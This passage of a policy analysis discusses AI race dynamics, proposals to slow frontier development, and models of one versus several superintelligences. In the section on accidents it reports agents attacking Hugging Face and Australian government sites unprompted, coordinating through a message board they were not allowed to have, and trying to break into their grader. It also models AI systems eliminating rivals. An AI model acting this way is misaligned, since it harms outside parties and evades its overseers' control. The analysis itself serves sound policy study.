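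The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but wanted open models to thrive, and warned that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the whole idea. His company sells the chips developers use to train models, so it would lose orders if they slowed down.

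The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, both reacted badly to Amodei's plan for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. Amodei had tied his plan to American export controls on chips, so Chinese readers had some reason to see it as a way to slow China down more than the United States.

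Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the industry should not regulate itself, and notes that the man proposing the pace runs the leading company. Whether a slowdown would protect the leader's position depends on its design. If every developer stopped for the same six months, the leader would end the pause as many months ahead as before. If developers had to stop at a given level of capability until they had suitable safeguards, the leader would reach the limit first, and the others could close the gap while it waited. Amodei prefers the second design and would leave the threshold to a regulator. Followers should find that version much easier to accept, provided the leader doesn't write the safety standards to fit its own methods.

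OpenAI answered Amodei's November essay within hours with its own proposal. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want a cap on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to prove it could manage the risks at one level before moving to the next. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a rough indicator of its intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity would be hard to compare across laboratories because they calculate it differently. OpenAI didn't explain what would happen to a company that exceeded the cap.

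Other critics think both companies ask for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. An agreement between American companies could therefore use up the lead without solving the problem. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China insists on racing.

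thezvi worries less about China overtaking. Catching up with a leader is easier than pushing beyond it, and a follower that depends on copying has less to copy when the leader stops. By that reasoning, a seven-month lead could pay for a pause longer than seven months. Nobody knows how much longer, because no leader has ever stopped for long enough to find out.

### Racing and secrecy

Leaders have so far combined caution with haste. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading in November. These releases broke no promise, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean stopping. But a competitor looking at that record would see little reason to slow its own releases.

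Hidden models are more unsettling than fast releases because rivals can't prepare for them. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major encryption standards. Publishing the work let the people who maintain those standards study it. But the announcement also showed foreign governments that a private American company had unreleased models that could advance research relevant to the security of their communications, and those governments had to rely on the company to reveal what it had found.

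A leader can reduce this fear by publishing dangerous findings quickly. Selling its best models, as Cotra proposes, would also help. But any model much better than the rest at hacking will, like Mythos, be too dangerous to release immediately.

### Accidents that harm outsiders

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have. Amodei describes agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to break into the system that graded them.

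The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He heads a competing company, though he admits that Anthropic's own models have caused similar, less serious incidents.

AI agents also broke into Australian government websites, UA.News reports, citing Euronews. OpenAI's agents breached Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Although Australia is a close American ally and has little reason to fear that Washington would use AI to overthrow its government, it now has a reason to want a say in how an American company tests its models.

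Accidents give rivals grounds to contest a lead that have nothing to do with the leader's intentions. In the earlier calculation, a rival should act if k (the chance that acting works) times qr (the chance that the lead becomes decisive and the leader uses it against the rival) is greater than the cost c. If the rival also expects to lose a share a of what it values through the leader's accidents, and acting would prevent those too, the condition becomes

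k(qr + a) > c

Suppose q is 0.3, r is 0.2 and k is 0.5. Without accidents (a = 0), the rival would accept a loss of up to 3%. If a is 0.04, it would accept up to 5%. A perfectly credible promise never to attack anyone would reduce r to zero, but the rival would still accept a loss of up to 2% to stop the accidents, and only better control of the systems can remove that motive.

A foreign government might also mistake an accident for an attack. The planned US–China incident channel can prevent this only if the developer knows what its agents have done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents had probably carried it out until four days later, a delay that could be too long in a crisis between nuclear powers.

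### One leader or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether humanity would be safer with one superintelligence or several, assuming the systems act on their own and seek power. Suppose each has a 10% chance of sharing human values. With only one, humanity has a 10% chance of having a superintelligence on its side. With many, about one in ten would be on humanity's side, and humans could also form alliances with some of the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively prefer several, unless the systems would probably fight long wars with human casualties.

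The 10% example assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently. But today's leading developers use similar methods, data and chips, and hire from the same pool of researchers. If one developer's method of aligning its models fails, the others' may fail for the same reason, and having several developers would then offer little protection.

The two authors also model whether the first system could eliminate the second. It can if

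attack time < lag + defence time

where the attack time is how long the first system needs to prepare an attack, the lag is how far behind the second one is, and the defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. With a lag of about 60 days, an attack that takes six and a defence that takes three, the first system almost certainly ends up alone. With a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes 30, the chance is about 0.3%. At today's typical gap of seven weeks, the second developer's system would survive only if an attack took more than seven weeks to prepare. The model assumes that systems would attack as soon as they could and leaves out the people and governments that might stop them.

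In the race model, more competitors make disaster more likely. This appears to contradict Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, but the two models cover different periods. Fewer competitors leave more time for precautions while developers are building the technology, and several independent systems check one another once it exists. A small group of developers that agreed on precautions could in principle have both advantages, which returns to Snidal's argument.

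Having several developers also protects against abuse of power better than having one, for the reasons Cotra gives, unless they collude or one government commands them all. A single leader, though, would be easier for its government to supervise in ordinary times.

It is less clear whether a dominant leader or a close race makes war between states more likely. A dominant leader gives others a reason to attack before its advantage grows, while close competitors have little to fear from one another today but must keep racing. Shared dangers can change the incentives in both cases. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between states and finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control can create conditions for cooperation. The September agreement to set up a US–China incident channel fits that finding,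 although it followed accidents that did little damage.

### Preparing to absorb a shock

A country that was harder to hurt could worry less about who leads in AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States rely on resilience to avoid strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes. The proposal is inspired by the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when a state that could survive an attack and still retaliate had less need to strike first.

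Mazarr's related proposal, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence became stable because neither side could gain by attacking first, but MAIM depends on each side being ready to do so. Mazarr would hide and disperse AI facilities, improve intelligence on China's progress, and keep investing so that the United States never fell far behind. He also wants stronger infrastructure, better cyber defences and plans for operating when systems fail, which would help against terrorists and runaway AI as well as China. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) also treats resilience as part of competing in AI.

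Unlike restraint or a pause, resilience doesn't require a country to trust its rivals, and it keeps its value if the lead changes hands. But building it is expensive and takes years, while a leader's models might find new weaknesses in weeks. If AI progressed ten times as fast, a ten-year programme to strengthen power grids and hospitals would protect them only against attacks that were outdated by the time it finished.

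A leader's resilience can frighten its rivals, too. The United States could attack others more safely if it could survive any retaliation, which is why the Soviet Union objected to American missile defences. The danger is smaller when both sides become harder to hurt. Repairs to shared software automatically protect both sides, because the same fix works on American and Chinese computers.
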